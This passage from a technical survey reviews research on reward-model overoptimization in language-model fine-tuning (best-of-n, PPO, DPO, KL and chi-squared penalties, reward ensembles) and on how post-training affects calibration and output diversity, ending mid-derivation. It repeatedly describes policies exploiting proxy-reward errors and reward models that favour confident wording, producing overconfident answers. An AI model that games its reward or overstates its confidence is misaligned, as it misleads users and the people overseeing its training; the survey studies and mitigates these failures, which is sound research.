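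For this reason, Gao and colleagues advise against using KL divergence to compare how hard different methods have optimized. This affects how to read comparisons at equal divergence, such as Tang and colleagues' curves for online and offline training. The curves show which method gets more quality at a given divergence, but a method can look safe on them because much of its divergence had nothing to do with the reward.

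The two methods look much more alike when gold reward is plotted against proxy reward. At first, PPO needed a larger rise in proxy score to match best-of-n's gold score, but its gold score later peaked higher. To a first approximation, the amount of reward hacking depended on how far a method raised the proxy score and how good the proxy was. This is the best direct evidence that reward hacking comes mostly from the reward, although it covers only two methods and one family of models.

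Adding a KL penalty to PPO raised the proxy score at a given KL divergence, as theory predicts, but did not measurably raise the gold score. Runs with different penalties followed the same curve of gold reward against divergence. A stronger penalty only made them stop earlier on that curve, as ending training sooner would have. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may be particularly sensitive to the training settings, and they used mostly default settings for PPO.

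Their formula also implies a benefit from collecting new labels during training. If a developer divides a distance $d$ into $k$ equal stages and trains a new reward model on fresh labels at each, the final gold reward rises by $b_{\mathrm{RL}}\, d \log k$, assuming the coefficients stay the same and the distances add up. Most of the damage from optimizing against a reward model comes late, so replacing the model sooner avoids some of it. The paper did not test this prediction, which must fail for very short stages.

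### Overoptimization without a reward model

DPO shows a similar pattern, even though it has no separate reward model to exploit. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on 92,000 pairs of summaries, using DPO, IPO and SLiC with seven values of $\beta$ each. If $\Delta$ is the difference between the log-ratios of the preferred and rejected responses, SLiC's loss is $\max(0,\, 1 - \beta\Delta)$, so a pair adds nothing to the loss once $\Delta$ reaches $1/\beta$. GPT-4 compared the models' summaries with those in the dataset, and the models' win rate stood in for the gold reward.

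With all three losses, the win rate rose and then fell as the KL divergence grew. Most runs of the 6.9-billion-parameter models with a weak constraint did best after a quarter of one pass through the data, then got worse while their divergence kept rising. A smaller set of runs with Gemma 2 2B on Anthropic's dialogue data showed similar trends for DPO and SLiC.

IPO was the least prone to this, and at 6.9 billion parameters it showed little or no decline. DPO and SLiC performed about equally. IPO also ended at lower divergences for the same $\beta$, which may account for much of its advantage. The comparison with SLiC still suggests that pulling a pair back after it overshoots its target gap may matter more than having a target. Both losses have a target, but only IPO pulls pairs back, and training on other pairs can easily push a pair past its target because all pairs share the same network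 weights.

Model size mattered more here than in the experiments with PPO. The 1-billion-parameter model moved much further from its starting point than the larger ones, reached lower win rates and began to decline almost at once. A likely reason is that the policy in DPO also serves as the reward model. Shrinking the policy makes the implicit reward worse, as shrinking the proxy reward model did for Gao and colleagues.

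The smallest models' implicit rewards also tracked summary length much more closely than the larger models' did. Adding a length penalty to DPO changed the trade-off between win rate and divergence but did not prevent the decline, so length was not the only problem.

A developer could easily miss the decline, because among models of the same size, neither the training loss nor the accuracy with which the implicit reward ranked pairs was clearly related to the win rate of the models' summaries. As the probability of the preferred responses fell, the win rate first improved and then deteriorated, so a fall in that probability is not a simple warning sign either.

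The curve for reinforcement learning fitted the win rates well, with half the error of a quadratic curve in the KL divergence. But a quadratic curve in $d$, the form that Gao and colleagues found for best-of-n, fitted about as well, so one cannot tell from the shape of the decline which method caused it.

These runs are weaker evidence of reward hacking than the experiments with a gold model because they had no separate proxy score that could be tracked as quality fell. People labeled the pairs and GPT-4 judged the results, so part of the decline could come from disagreement between GPT-4 and the human labelers. Some of it may also be ordinary overfitting to a fixed dataset.

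### How much optimization the data can support

Gao and colleagues found no clean law for the effect of more comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. In their model, each possible response has a gold reward drawn independently from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$, and each response suits a given prompt with probability $p$. A policy that learns from $M$ comparisons and has a KL budget of $K$ can raise the average gold reward by at most

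$$\sigma \sqrt{2 \min\{K,\; \log(1 + 2pM)\}}$$

The proof combines two limits. The first comes from the KL budget and caps the gain at $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$, a bound Mroueh also proved. Because the rewards follow a normal distribution under the reference model, a standard inequality bounds $t$ times the gain by $K + t^2\sigma^2/2$ for any $t > 0$. Setting $t = \sqrt{2K}/\sigma$ gives the tightest bound on the gain.

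The second limit comes from the data. $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ different responses and provide no information about any others, so choosing a response outside the data yields only an average reward. On average, at most $2pM$ of the compared responses suit the prompt. Even if their rewards were known exactly, the policy could do no better than pick the best of them. The expected maximum of $N$ normal draws exceeds their mean by at most $\sigma\sqrt{2\log N}$. Applying this bound to the suitable responses, and accounting for the case where there are none, gives the second limit.

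Increasing the KL divergence no longer raises the ceiling once $K$ reaches $\log(1 + 2pM)$. The next table shows this for $p = 1\%$, an arbitrary choice.

| Comparisons | KL divergence at which the ceiling stops rising | Highest possible gain | Draws needed to reach that divergence with best-of-n |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 4.1 | 2.9σ | 165 |
| 30,000 | 6.4 | 3.6σ | 1,630 |
| 300,000 | 8.7 | 4.2σ | 16,300 |

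Ten times as many comparisons justify only 2.3 more units of KL divergence. Going from 30,000 to 300,000 raises the ceiling by 17%.

Aouad and colleagues also construct a dataset and a proxy that come within a constant factor of the bound, so its shape is roughly right. The bound explains why the gold reward levels off but not why it falls. Their proxy scores each response at its expected gold reward given the data, and maximizing such a proxy never lowers the gold reward on average. For the gold reward to fall, the proxy must be overconfident about some responses.

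Their experiments used a Llama model with 70 billion parameters as the gold reward model and Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters as proxies. The training data ranged from 600 to 300,000 comparisons, with 300 for each prompt. For each proxy, they sampled 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts and found the highest average gold reward at any $n$. They then fitted four curves to the results, each with two free parameters. The table shows the share of variation that each curve explained for best-of-n selection with noise-free labels.

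| Proxy | $\sqrt{\log M}$ | $\log M$ | $\sqrt{M}$ | $M$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 99.2% | 99.0% | 80.3% | 57.1% |
| 4B | 97.2% | – | 72.1% | – |

Gains clearly grow with something like the logarithm of the number of comparisons. The evidence for the square root is weaker, because the curves with and without it have nearly the same shape over this range. Statistical tests favored the square root for the two larger proxies but could not distinguish the curves for the smallest. With noisy labels, which reversed about a third of the preferences, the fits fell to around 95%, and plain $\log M$ fit very slightly better for the 0.6B proxy.

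The researchers also replaced best-of-n with exponential tilting, which reweights the same sampled responses to match an ideal KL-penalized policy, and the fits hardly changed. This supports the view that the optimizer matters little when optimization is exact, but neither procedure trains a policy. The experiments did not include PPO or DPO, whose training errors could change the height and location of the peak.

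### When a KL penalty does not protect

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that a KL penalty can fail to prevent reward hacking even when it keeps the policy close to the reference model. The paper models the proxy reward as true quality plus an error. If the error is heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential, a policy can achieve an arbitrarily high proxy reward at an arbitrarily small KL divergence while its true quality stays about the same.

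Suppose the error in the proxy reward exceeds $t$ with probability $1/t^3$, for any $t$ above 1. Under the reference model, one response in a billion has an error above 1,000. A policy that gives such responses 1% of the time, and otherwise matches the reference model, raises its average proxy reward by about 15 at a KL divergence of 0.15. A policy that gives responses with errors above a million 0.001% of the time gets the same gain at a divergence of 0.0003. If the errors were normally distributed with the same standard deviation, a gain of 15 would require a divergence of at least 150.

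Raising $\beta$ does not solve the problem, because the penalty for the exploit can be arbitrarily small. Kwa and colleagues prove that, under slightly stronger assumptions, a system that instead keeps only responses above a reward threshold also approaches average quality as the threshold rises. Limiting the reward to a fixed range prevents this failure.

The researchers found little sign of heavy tails in practice. Scores from two open reward models looked approximately normal on most samples, though one test with random text was ambiguous. The researchers also searched directly for text that one of the models, Starling 7B, would overrate. A policy that produced the best result 1% of the time would have raised the average reward by about 0.02 at a divergence of 13, which is a very small gain for that much divergence. A stronger search might find worse cases. Even with heavy tails, training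 might never find the exploits that require little divergence, since many other policies also score well.

Light-tailed errors alone don't prevent overoptimization. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the errors are also independent of quality, weakening the penalty makes true quality rise without limit, provided quality has no upper bound. In the simplest case, where quality and error are both normal with equal variance, each additional point of proxy reward raises quality by half a point. But Gao and colleagues observed quality fall. The most likely explanation is that errors depend on quality.

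Suppose quality follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. The proxy's scores have random errors with a standard deviation of 2 for answers with a quality between −1 and 1, and no errors for all other answers. The proxy is then right on average at every level of quality. An answer can score 10 because its quality is ten standard deviations above the mean, or because it is mediocre and its error is about five standard deviations. The second case is far more common, so nearly all the answers with the highest scores are mediocre. If the largest errors belonged to bad answers instead, strong optimization would make the policy worse.

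### Penalties that grow faster than KL

KL divergence averages the logarithm of the ratio between a response's new and old probabilities, and the logarithm grows slowly. The chi-squared divergence averages the ratio itself:

$$\chi^2(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\!\left[\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)} - 1\right]$$

A response that has become 1,000 times as likely as under the reference model contributes 6.9 to the average in the KL divergence and 999 to the average in the chi-squared divergence. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, argue that the chi-squared divergence better reflects the danger from reward model error. A reward model learns mostly from responses typical of the reference model, and the chi-squared divergence limits how much its error can grow when it scores a different policy's responses.

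χPO changes one line of DPO, replacing $\log\rho$ with $\rho + \log\rho$, where $\rho$ is a response's probability under the trained model divided by its probability under the reference model. This adds a chi-squared penalty to DPO's implicit KL penalty. Suppose a flawed reward gives 1 to a bad response that the reference model produces 0.1% of the time, and 0 to everything else. With $\beta = 0.1$, the optimal policy under the KL penalty alone produces the bad response 96% of the time. With both penalties, it does so 0.9% of the time. The penalties are just as strong when a rare response deserves its high score, so the policy also gives up some real improvements.

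Huang and colleagues trained Pythia 1B on the summarization data with both losses, keeping the learning rate and other shared settings equal. The table gives win rates in percent, judged by GPT-4o and averaged over three seeds.

| β | Passes over the data | DPO | χPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 55.8 | 56.5 |
| 0.05 | 2 | 50.3 | 56.1 |
| 0.05 | 4 | 38.0 | 48.0 |
| 0.005 | 1 | 14.7 | 50.6 |
| 0.005 | 2 | 3.4 | 52.8 |
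| 0.005 | 4 | 0.5 | 51.6 |

The two methods are indistinguishable at DPO's usual setting (first row). χPO does better when training runs too long or $\beta$ is too small. A careful developer would have avoided the collapse anyway by searching for the right settings, but χPO prevented it without that search. The same $\beta$ also imposes a stronger penalty in χPO, so part of the difference comes from the penalty's strength rather than its type. Both methods learned from the same pairs, so the table shows how much the choice of regularizer can matter.

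Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, reach the same divergence from another direction. They assume only that proxy and true reward have a correlation of $r$ on the reference policy's behavior. If $\tilde G$ is the rise in proxy reward and $G$ the rise in true reward, each measured in standard deviations under the reference policy, then

$$G \;\ge\; \frac{1}{r}\left(\tilde G - \sqrt{(1 - r^2)\,\chi^2}\right)$$

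If the proxy and true rewards have a correlation of 0.8 and the chi-squared divergence is 1, a rise of 0.9 in the proxy guarantees a rise of at least 0.375 in the true reward. At a divergence of 4, the same proxy rise doesn't guarantee any rise in the true reward. Laidlaw and colleagues count a policy as reward hacking only if its true reward falls below the reference policy's. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) adopts the same definition, so a policy whose true reward has fallen from its peak but is still higher than the SFT model's doesn't count as reward hacking.

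A test of the idea used PPO, with a large reward model as the true reward and a smaller one as the proxy. The SFT model had a true reward of 16.37, and training without a penalty lowered it to 9.16. With the best coefficient for each penalty, the median true reward over five runs was 16.81 for KL and 16.94 for chi-squared. This difference of 0.13 is smaller than the spread between runs with the KL penalty (0.27), so chi-squared's steadier results are stronger evidence in its favor than its higher reward.

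The KL penalty's large benefit here is compatible with the finding that it did not improve the trade-off, because Laidlaw and colleagues compared runs at the end of training, when the unpenalized policy had gone far past any peak in true reward. Stopping the unpenalized run earlier might have helped as much as the penalty did.

For systems that act over many steps, where the penalty applies may matter more than which divergence it uses. In a simulation of insulin dosing, small changes to each dose added up to dangerous glucose levels. The starting policy had a true reward of −72.6 thousand. Training with a KL penalty on the choice of dose left the reward slightly lower, at −73.4 thousand. A KL penalty on the combinations of patient states and doses that the policy produced raised it to −48.9 thousand, and a chi-squared penalty on the same combinations raised it to −47.6 thousand. The two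 placements are equivalent when a language model writes a single response, but they can differ when it uses tools or holds a long conversation.

### Combining several reward models

A penalty leaves the reward model's errors in place. Another approach is to reduce them by combining several reward models, in the hope that they make different mistakes. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues at Google tested this in *Helping or Herding?* (2023). They pretrained five T5 language models at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed, and fine-tuned each one five times, which gave 25 reward models for each size and task.

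The 25 reward models were almost equally accurate on held-out preference data. On summarization, those of the largest size averaged 71.4%, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. Yet two models from different pretraining runs chose different best responses from 16 candidates more than half the time, for both summaries and dialogue. Disagreement grew as PPO trained a policy against one of the models, especially with a weak KL penalty. Accuracy on ordinary data therefore does not determine how a reward model behaves under optimization, and two teams with the same optimizer and preference data could end up with policies that exploit different errors.

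An ensemble can use this disagreement to lower a response's score. One rule that Eisenstein and colleagues tried subtracts the standard deviation of the models' scores from their average. If one of five models gives a bad response a score of 3 and the others give it 0, the average is 0.6 and the standard deviation is 1.2, so the combined score is −0.6. If all five give it 3, the combined score is 3, and the ensemble offers no protection.

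In their experiments, ensembles of five reward models did better than single reward models in both best-of-n and PPO, and ensembles from different pretraining runs did better than those that differed only in fine-tuning. Ensembles also improved the trade-off between reward and KL divergence, which the KL penalty alone had not done for Gao and colleagues. But some reward hacking remained because every model in the ensemble shared the same error. Policies trained for factual accuracy wrote summaries that were too short, those trained for summary quality wrote too much, and assistants trained for helpfulness overused formulaic answers. Coste and colleagues had earlier been more optimistic about ensembles, but they used synthetic labels instead of human ones.

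Shared errors also limit what experiments with a gold reward model can detect. Reward models with the same pretraining overrated each other's chosen responses, compared with models pretrained separately. A gold model and a proxy from the same family, as in the original OpenAI experiments, may therefore make some of the same mistakes. If they do, the measured gap between their scores will understate the reward hacking that people would notice.

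## Measurements of calibration

Preference fine-tuning can make a model's answers more accurate but its confidence a less reliable guide to whether they are correct. Early reports attributed this loss of calibration to reinforcement learning as a whole. Later experiments kept the same optimizer and changed only the reward, and calibration improved a great deal, so the reward causes at least part of the problem.

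### Three kinds of confidence and two measures

Researchers use "confidence" for three different things. Answer-token probability is the probability that the model assigns to the words of its answer, for example 0.9 for the letter B in a multiple-choice question. Stated confidence is a number that the model writes, such as "80% sure". Self-judgment is the probability that the model assigns to "Yes" compared with "No" when a researcher asks it whether its answer was correct. The three can differ for the same answer, and training can change one without changing the others. *Cal-DPO* (Xiao, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) uses "calibration" differently, to mean matching the scale of DPO's implicit reward to that of the true reward.

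Expected calibration error (ECE) measures how far confidence is from accuracy. Researchers sort the answers into groups with similar confidence and average the gaps:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\big|\text{accuracy}_b - \text{confidence}_b\big|$$

where $n_b$ is the number of answers in group $b$ and $N$ the total. AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures whether confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. It is the chance that a random correct answer has higher confidence than a random wrong one, with ties counting half.

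Suppose a model gives five answers with 90% confidence, of which four are right, and five with 60% confidence, of which two are right. The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 0.1 and 0.2, so the ECE is 0.15. The AUROC is 0.71. If the model had reported 80% and 40% instead, its ECE would be zero and its AUROC would still be 0.71.

A model that is always 100% confident has an AUROC of 0.5, no better than chance, and an ECE of one minus its accuracy. Its ECE falls whenever its accuracy rises, even though its confidence still doesn't distinguish correct answers from wrong ones. This effect contributes to several of the results below.

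### Before and after post-training

OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 plotted confidence against accuracy on multiple-choice questions before and after post-training. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) summarizes the evidence as showing that base models are reasonably well calibrated on such questions, and that later training harms this even when accuracy improves. However, *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) reports that Tian and colleagues (2023) found stated confidence better calibrated than the models' own probabilities in models trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback.

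*The Alignment Paradox* compares five base models with their post-trained versions on 22,267 factual questions. For Llama 3.1 8B, ECE rose from 0.018 to 0.262 after post-training. Across the five pairs, wrong answers with a confidence of at least 95% became 10 to 35 times as common. The chat format caused some of this increase, but in three models tested without that format, such errors were still 4 to 14 times as common as in the base models. Accuracy also fell in all five pairs, which adds to the ECE of an overconfident model.

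These comparisons treat post-training as one step. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) compared the base, SFT and DPO versions of one Mistral 7B model. They sampled 50 answers per question and measured the model's confidence as the share of answers with the most common meaning. The DPO version was clearly miscalibrated, and the other two were better calibrated. But the DPO stage also introduced new data, so the DPO loss function may not be the cause.

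### One model trained three ways

Xie, Liu and Yao (2026), in *Know When You're Wrong*, came closer to a controlled comparison. They trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on seven tasks with SFT, GRPO and DPO for 1,600 steps each, giving every method the same 5,000 examples per task. For the four tasks with fixed answer options, confidence was the chosen option's share of the total probability assigned to the options. For the other three (GSM8K's arithmetic problems, and trivia with and without retrieved documents), confidence was the model's self-judgment, which the training data also covered. The table gives averages over the tasks. The last column, calculated from the published results, leaves out GSM8K.

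| Model | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC | AUROC without GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 78.2% | 0.163 | 0.806 | 0.812 |
| SFT | 82.0% | 0.034 | 0.879 | 0.876 |
| GRPO | 80.6% | 0.135 | 0.809 | 0.811 |
| DPO | 81.3% | 0.117 | 0.785 | 0.811 |

Xie and colleagues write in their abstract that GRPO and DPO degraded the reliability of confidence, but both methods lowered ECE, which the researchers attribute to higher accuracy. DPO did lower the average AUROC, but the whole drop came from GSM8K, where AUROC fell from 0.773 to 0.629. The preference data for solving those problems paired a correct solution with an empty response, which teaches a model little about telling good solutions from bad ones. The drop may therefore come from the data rather than DPO's loss.

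SFT's ECE is at least 0.083 lower than that of GRPO or DPO, which differ from each other by only 0.018. When Xie and colleagues sorted the CommonsenseQA answers into tenths by confidence, the GRPO model's second-lowest tenth had an average confidence of 100.0% and an accuracy of 54%. For the SFT model, the figures were 61.4% and 61%. The GRPO model was also severely underconfident on some trivia answers. It assigned one tenth of them about a 1% chance of being right, but 44% were right.

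Poor calibration limits a system that looks up documents only when the model is unsure. With the original model, raising the confidence threshold from 0.1 to 0.9 increased the share of trivia questions that triggered a search only from 25% to 31%. With the SFT model, the share ranged from 2% to 84%, and searching on 58% of questions gave 95% of the possible gain in accuracy.

Qwen3's developers had already used GRPO as the model's last training stage. The experiment therefore shows that SFT can correct a model's overconfidence and that DPO or more GRPO mostly does not. It doesn't show how GRPO or DPO would affect a well-calibrated model. Xie and colleagues also used a KL coefficient of 0.001 for GRPO and a $\beta$ of 0.05 for DPO, and did not match the trained models' KL divergences.

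### Why imitation tends to calibrate

Suppose the right answer is "yes" for 60% of some group of questions, and the model has no way to tell them apart. If it says "yes" with probability $q$, the average SFT loss is

$$-0.6\log q - 0.4\log(1-q)$$

which is lowest at $q = 0.6$. With a reward of 1 for a correct answer, the average reward is $0.6q + 0.4(1-q)$, which keeps rising until $q = 1$ unless a KL penalty stops it earlier. DPO does fit a probability of 60%, but as the rate at which "yes" is preferred to "no". With $\beta = 0.05$ and a reference model that says "yes" 60% of the time, its best policy says "yes" 99.98% of the time.

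Nakkiran and colleagues generalize the argument for SFT. They prove that a model is calibrated exactly when no adjustment based on its confidence alone would lower its cross-entropy loss, the loss used in pretraining and SFT. For example, if a model is right on only 60% of the questions where it is 70% confident, lowering its confidence on those questions reduces the loss. This adjustment is simple enough that training will probably make it. Their theory gives no reason to expect calibration from DPO or reinforcement learning, but it does not rule it out.

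It also requires the model to know roughly what it will answer before it starts writing. Base models became underconfident when they reasoned step by step about mathematics, even without training on a reward. Reasoning alone can therefore disturb calibration, which complicates comparisons between models that reason and models that don't.

Yaldiz, Spiliopoulou and colleagues (2026) compared SFT and GRPO in *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs*, training three Qwen3 models on commonsense questions and content moderation. In all twelve combinations of model and dataset, SFT had a lower ECE than GRPO, and GRPO had a lower ECE than the model before this training. On CommonsenseQA, the 1.7B model's ECE was 0.299 before training, 0.244 after GRPO and 0.074 after SFT. However, the GRPO models reasoned before answering and the SFT models did not, so the training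 method was not the only difference between them.

Yaldiz and colleagues tested what the answer token's probability meant after reasoning by replacing the model's reasoning with reasoning from another question that supported a different answer. The model switched to that answer in 92% to 100% of cases, again with a probability close to 1. The probability therefore reflected how clearly the reasoning supported an answer rather than whether the answer was right. Even before training, at least 94% of sampled responses had an answer probability above 0.99, so GRPO had almost no responses with a lower answer probability to reward.

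The same problem may explain why GRPO changed so little in Xie and colleagues' experiments. When a model puts nearly all its probability on one answer, all eight samples give that answer, and GRPO has no differences in reward to learn from.

Yaldiz and colleagues' remedy keeps the reward but replaces GRPO's loss, on the answer token only, with one that pushes the probability toward 1 if the answer is right and toward an even split among the options if it is wrong. This lowered the 1.7B model's ECE on CommonsenseQA from 0.244 to 0.160 at the same accuracy. However, minimizing this loss does not produce perfect calibration. If a two-option answer is right 60% of the time, the loss is lowest at a confidence of 80%.

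DPO's loss can also affect calibration. *The Alignment Paradox* tests a version of the loss that limits how far training can widen the gap between competing tokens. Training with this version for several passes through the data produced up to 35% fewer high-confidence errors than ordinary DPO.

*Post-Training Shifts Confidence* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2026) found that SFT gave more useful confidence than GRPO before the model reasoned, but less useful confidence afterwards. The study trained copies of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the same mathematics problems with each method, and measured confidence from the spread of next-token probabilities. Before any reasoning, the GRPO model's confidence was worse than chance at predicting which problems it would solve, with an AUROC of 0.32 against 0.53 for the SFT model. After reasoning, voting among only the most confident tenth of responses, instead of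 all of them, raised the GRPO model's accuracy from 57.4% to 62.8% but lowered the SFT model's from 59.8% to 54.4%. The SFT model was trained to imitate a stronger model's solutions, so the two methods differed in the source of the responses as well as in the loss.

### Correcting the reward within PPO

If the reward causes overconfidence, correcting the reward should help without changing the optimizer. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) first tested whether reward models prefer confident wording by adding a high confidence score to one copy of a response and a low one to another. The reward models consistently favored the copy with the high confidence score, even when annotators had rejected the response.

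They corrected this in two ways. PPO-M fine-tunes the reward model to prefer high stated confidence on good responses and low stated confidence on bad ones. PPO-C leaves the reward model alone. It scores the response with the confidence statement removed, giving $\hat r$, and then adjusts that score:

$$r = \hat r + 2\,(\hat r - \bar r)(s - 0.5)$$

where $\bar r$ is a running average of past rewards and $s$ the stated confidence from 0 to 1. A response that scores 1 point below average loses another 0.8 if the model claimed 90% confidence, and gains 0.8 if it claimed 10%.

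The next table shows their results for Llama 3 8B, averaged over six datasets, with the model answering directly. The row "PPO, asked for confidence" is the best control for PPO-M because it uses the same prompts with the uncorrected reward model.

| Method | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 0.426 | 0.551 |
| PPO | 0.411 | 0.545 |
| PPO, asked for confidence | 0.459 | 0.506 |
| PPO-M | 0.375 | 0.556 |
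| PPO-C | 0.334 | 0.542 |

Leng and colleagues write that ordinary PPO worsened calibration, but average ECE fell slightly for this model and rose only from 0.396 to 0.401 for Mistral 7B. The larger rise came when training prompts asked for a confidence score, because the reward model's bias could then affect that score. With the same prompts, correcting the reward model lowered ECE by more than it had risen.

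AUROC stayed close to chance with both corrections. Training mostly lowered the models' stated confidence overall, and barely improved how well it distinguished wrong answers from correct ones.

The approach also works with DPO. Leng and colleagues started with a Mistral 7B model already trained with DPO and trained it further on ordinary preference pairs plus pairs that differed only in stated confidence. The model's average ECE, which had been 0.395, the same as the SFT model's, fell to 0.264, and its AUROC rose from 0.553 to 0.609. Training on the ordinary pairs alone lowered ECE to 0.325, so the confidence pairs account for only part of that drop. Since similar corrections helped under both PPO and DPO, a lack of information about confidence in the preference data explains the poor calibration better than a defect specific to either optimizer.

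### Rewarding honest confidence

When a program checks the answers, the reward can include calibration directly. Damani and colleagues had a model state a confidence $q$ with each answer and rewarded it with

$$R = c - (q - c)^2$$

where $c$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The squared term is the Brier score, a proper scoring rule, which means that a forecaster gets the best average score by reporting the true probability. If an answer has a probability $p$ of being correct, the average reward is

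$$p^2 - (q - p)^2$$

For any answer, the expected reward is highest when the reported confidence $q$ equals the probability $p$ that the answer is correct. Among answers reported this way, the one most likely to be correct has the highest expected reward. With $p = 0.7$, the expected reward is 0.49 for reporting 70% and 0.40 for claiming certainty. A reward for correctness alone averages 0.7 in both cases.

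Some proper scoring rules can favor deliberately wrong answers even when combined with a reward for correctness. If the logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome replaces the Brier score, an answer with a 30% chance of being correct and an honest stated confidence of 30% earns −0.31 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer with a stated confidence of 0% earns 0. A reward for calibration without the correctness term has the same problem.

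Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several paragraphs, after removing some of the relevant paragraphs. For both rewards, they used GRPO without a KL penalty. The right-hand columns show average results on six datasets from outside the training task.

| Model | HotpotQA accuracy | ECE | AUROC | Other datasets, accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
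|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Reward for correctness | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Correctness and Brier score | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

The model trained for correctness alone has an ECE equal to one minus its accuracy and an AUROC of 0.50, as would a model that always claims certainty. Training lowered ECE on HotpotQA only because the model answered more questions correctly. ECE rose on the other datasets, where accuracy hardly changed.

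Adding the Brier score to the reward nearly eliminated calibration error on HotpotQA, while accuracy fell by 0.9 points. AUROC also rose, so the model's confidence better separated correct answers from incorrect ones. This model's prompt also included an instruction to analyze its uncertainty, but most of the improvement came from the reward. Adding the instruction to the correctness-only model's prompt lowered its ECE only from 0.37 to 0.34, and removing the analysis from the Brier-trained model raised its ECE to just 0.09. The Brier-trained model was still overconfident on unfamiliar tasks, where its ECE was 0.21, which is large.

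The choice of scoring rule matters when training is imperfect. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) describes a family of proper scoring rules that penalize underconfidence more than overconfidence. At one setting, if an answer has a 50% chance of being correct, the penalty for stating 10% confidence is nearly three times the penalty for stating 90%, whereas the Brier score penalizes both equally. A model that misses the optimum under such an asymmetric rule would tend to be overconfident.

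The optimizer still affects how much the reward influences training. *CALIBER* (2026) points out that under GRPO, a calibration reward has little influence if it hardly varies among the responses to a prompt.

### The missing comparison at equal KL

No published study appears to compare the calibration of PPO, DPO and best-of-n at equal KL divergence. Such a study would need to start from a well-calibrated model, because a model that is already certain of every answer has little room to become more overconfident. It would also need to measure all three kinds of confidence, since the optimizers could affect them differently.

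Best-of-n would be especially informative because each answer keeps the token probabilities of the reference model. If that model is calibrated and selection raises accuracy from 60% to 70%, those probabilities become about 10 points too low. Stated confidence could instead become too high, because a reward model that gives higher scores to confident wording would cause the most confident of the $n$ responses to be selected. If best-of-n inflated stated confidence as much as PPO does at the same KL divergence, the reward model would be enough to explain the overconfidence.

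## Measurements of output diversity

Preference fine-tuning often makes models put nearly all their probability on one answer, so they become repetitive, and overconfident when that answer is wrong. Some of this loss of variety would occur with any optimizer, because at the values of $\beta$ that developers normally use, the ideal solution that PPO and DPO share is much less varied than the preferences behind it. Training can also remove more variety than the ideal solution requires, but the evidence for this comes from tasks that reward correct answers rather than from human preferences.

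### Why diversity measures conflict

Researchers usually sample several responses, often 16, to the same prompt and measure how much the responses differ. Lexical measures count distinct word sequences. A common one, expectation-adjusted distinct (EAD), corrects for length, because long texts repeat sequences more often. Embedding measures use a separate model to turn each response into a vector, then average the cosine distance between pairs of vectors. This distance is zero when two vectors point in the same direction. Entailment measures use a classifier that predicts whether one text follows from another.

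The same responses can count as different on one of these measures and similar on another. "Go hiking in the hills" and "Take a long walk up a mountain" share no words but mean nearly the same thing, so they count as different on a lexical measure and similar on an embedding measure. "The bridge opened in 1923" and "The bridge opened in 1932" have almost the same words and probably similar vectors, but neither follows from the other.

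Results also depend on whether researchers compare responses within one prompt or across prompts. A model that gives one fixed reply to each prompt has no diversity within a prompt, although its replies to different prompts may vary widely. Best-of-n depends on diversity within a prompt. A model can also vary its plots but repeat the same details from story to story. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) gives the example of a DPO model that keeps using the name Amelia when asked for stories about a doctor.

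Diversity scores are hard to interpret without a measure of quality, because random text is extremely diverse. Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*, asked models for 32 programs for each of 108 open-ended tasks and ran the programs on test inputs. They counted two working programs as different only if their outputs differed. Preference-tuned models wrote programs with less varied wording and structure than SFT models did, and their working programs duplicated each other's behavior more often. But so many more of their programs worked that they scored higher on the combined measure of quality and diversity. In creative writing, preference tuning was associated with more varied word sequences but less variety in content, as judged by a language model. The study compared released models whose training differed in several ways,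 so the results are better evidence of how much the choice of measure matters than of what any one method does.

Counting distinct correct answers has a similar problem, because the count rises with accuracy as well as diversity. Suppose a question has two correct answers. One model is right 20% of the time and gives each answer equally often when it is right. Another is always right but gives the same answer 90% of the time. In eight attempts, the first model gives 1.1 distinct correct answers on average and the second gives 1.6, so the more repetitive model looks more diverse. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (d'Aliberti, Abdulhai et al., 2026) avoids this by measuring the chance that two correct responses differ, which is 50% for the first model and 18% for the second.

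### What the shared optimum predicts

Slocum and colleagues express the ideal policy in terms of how many people prefer each response. If a share $p$ of people prefer A to B, the Bradley–Terry reward gap is $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, and putting this gap into the tilted optimum gives

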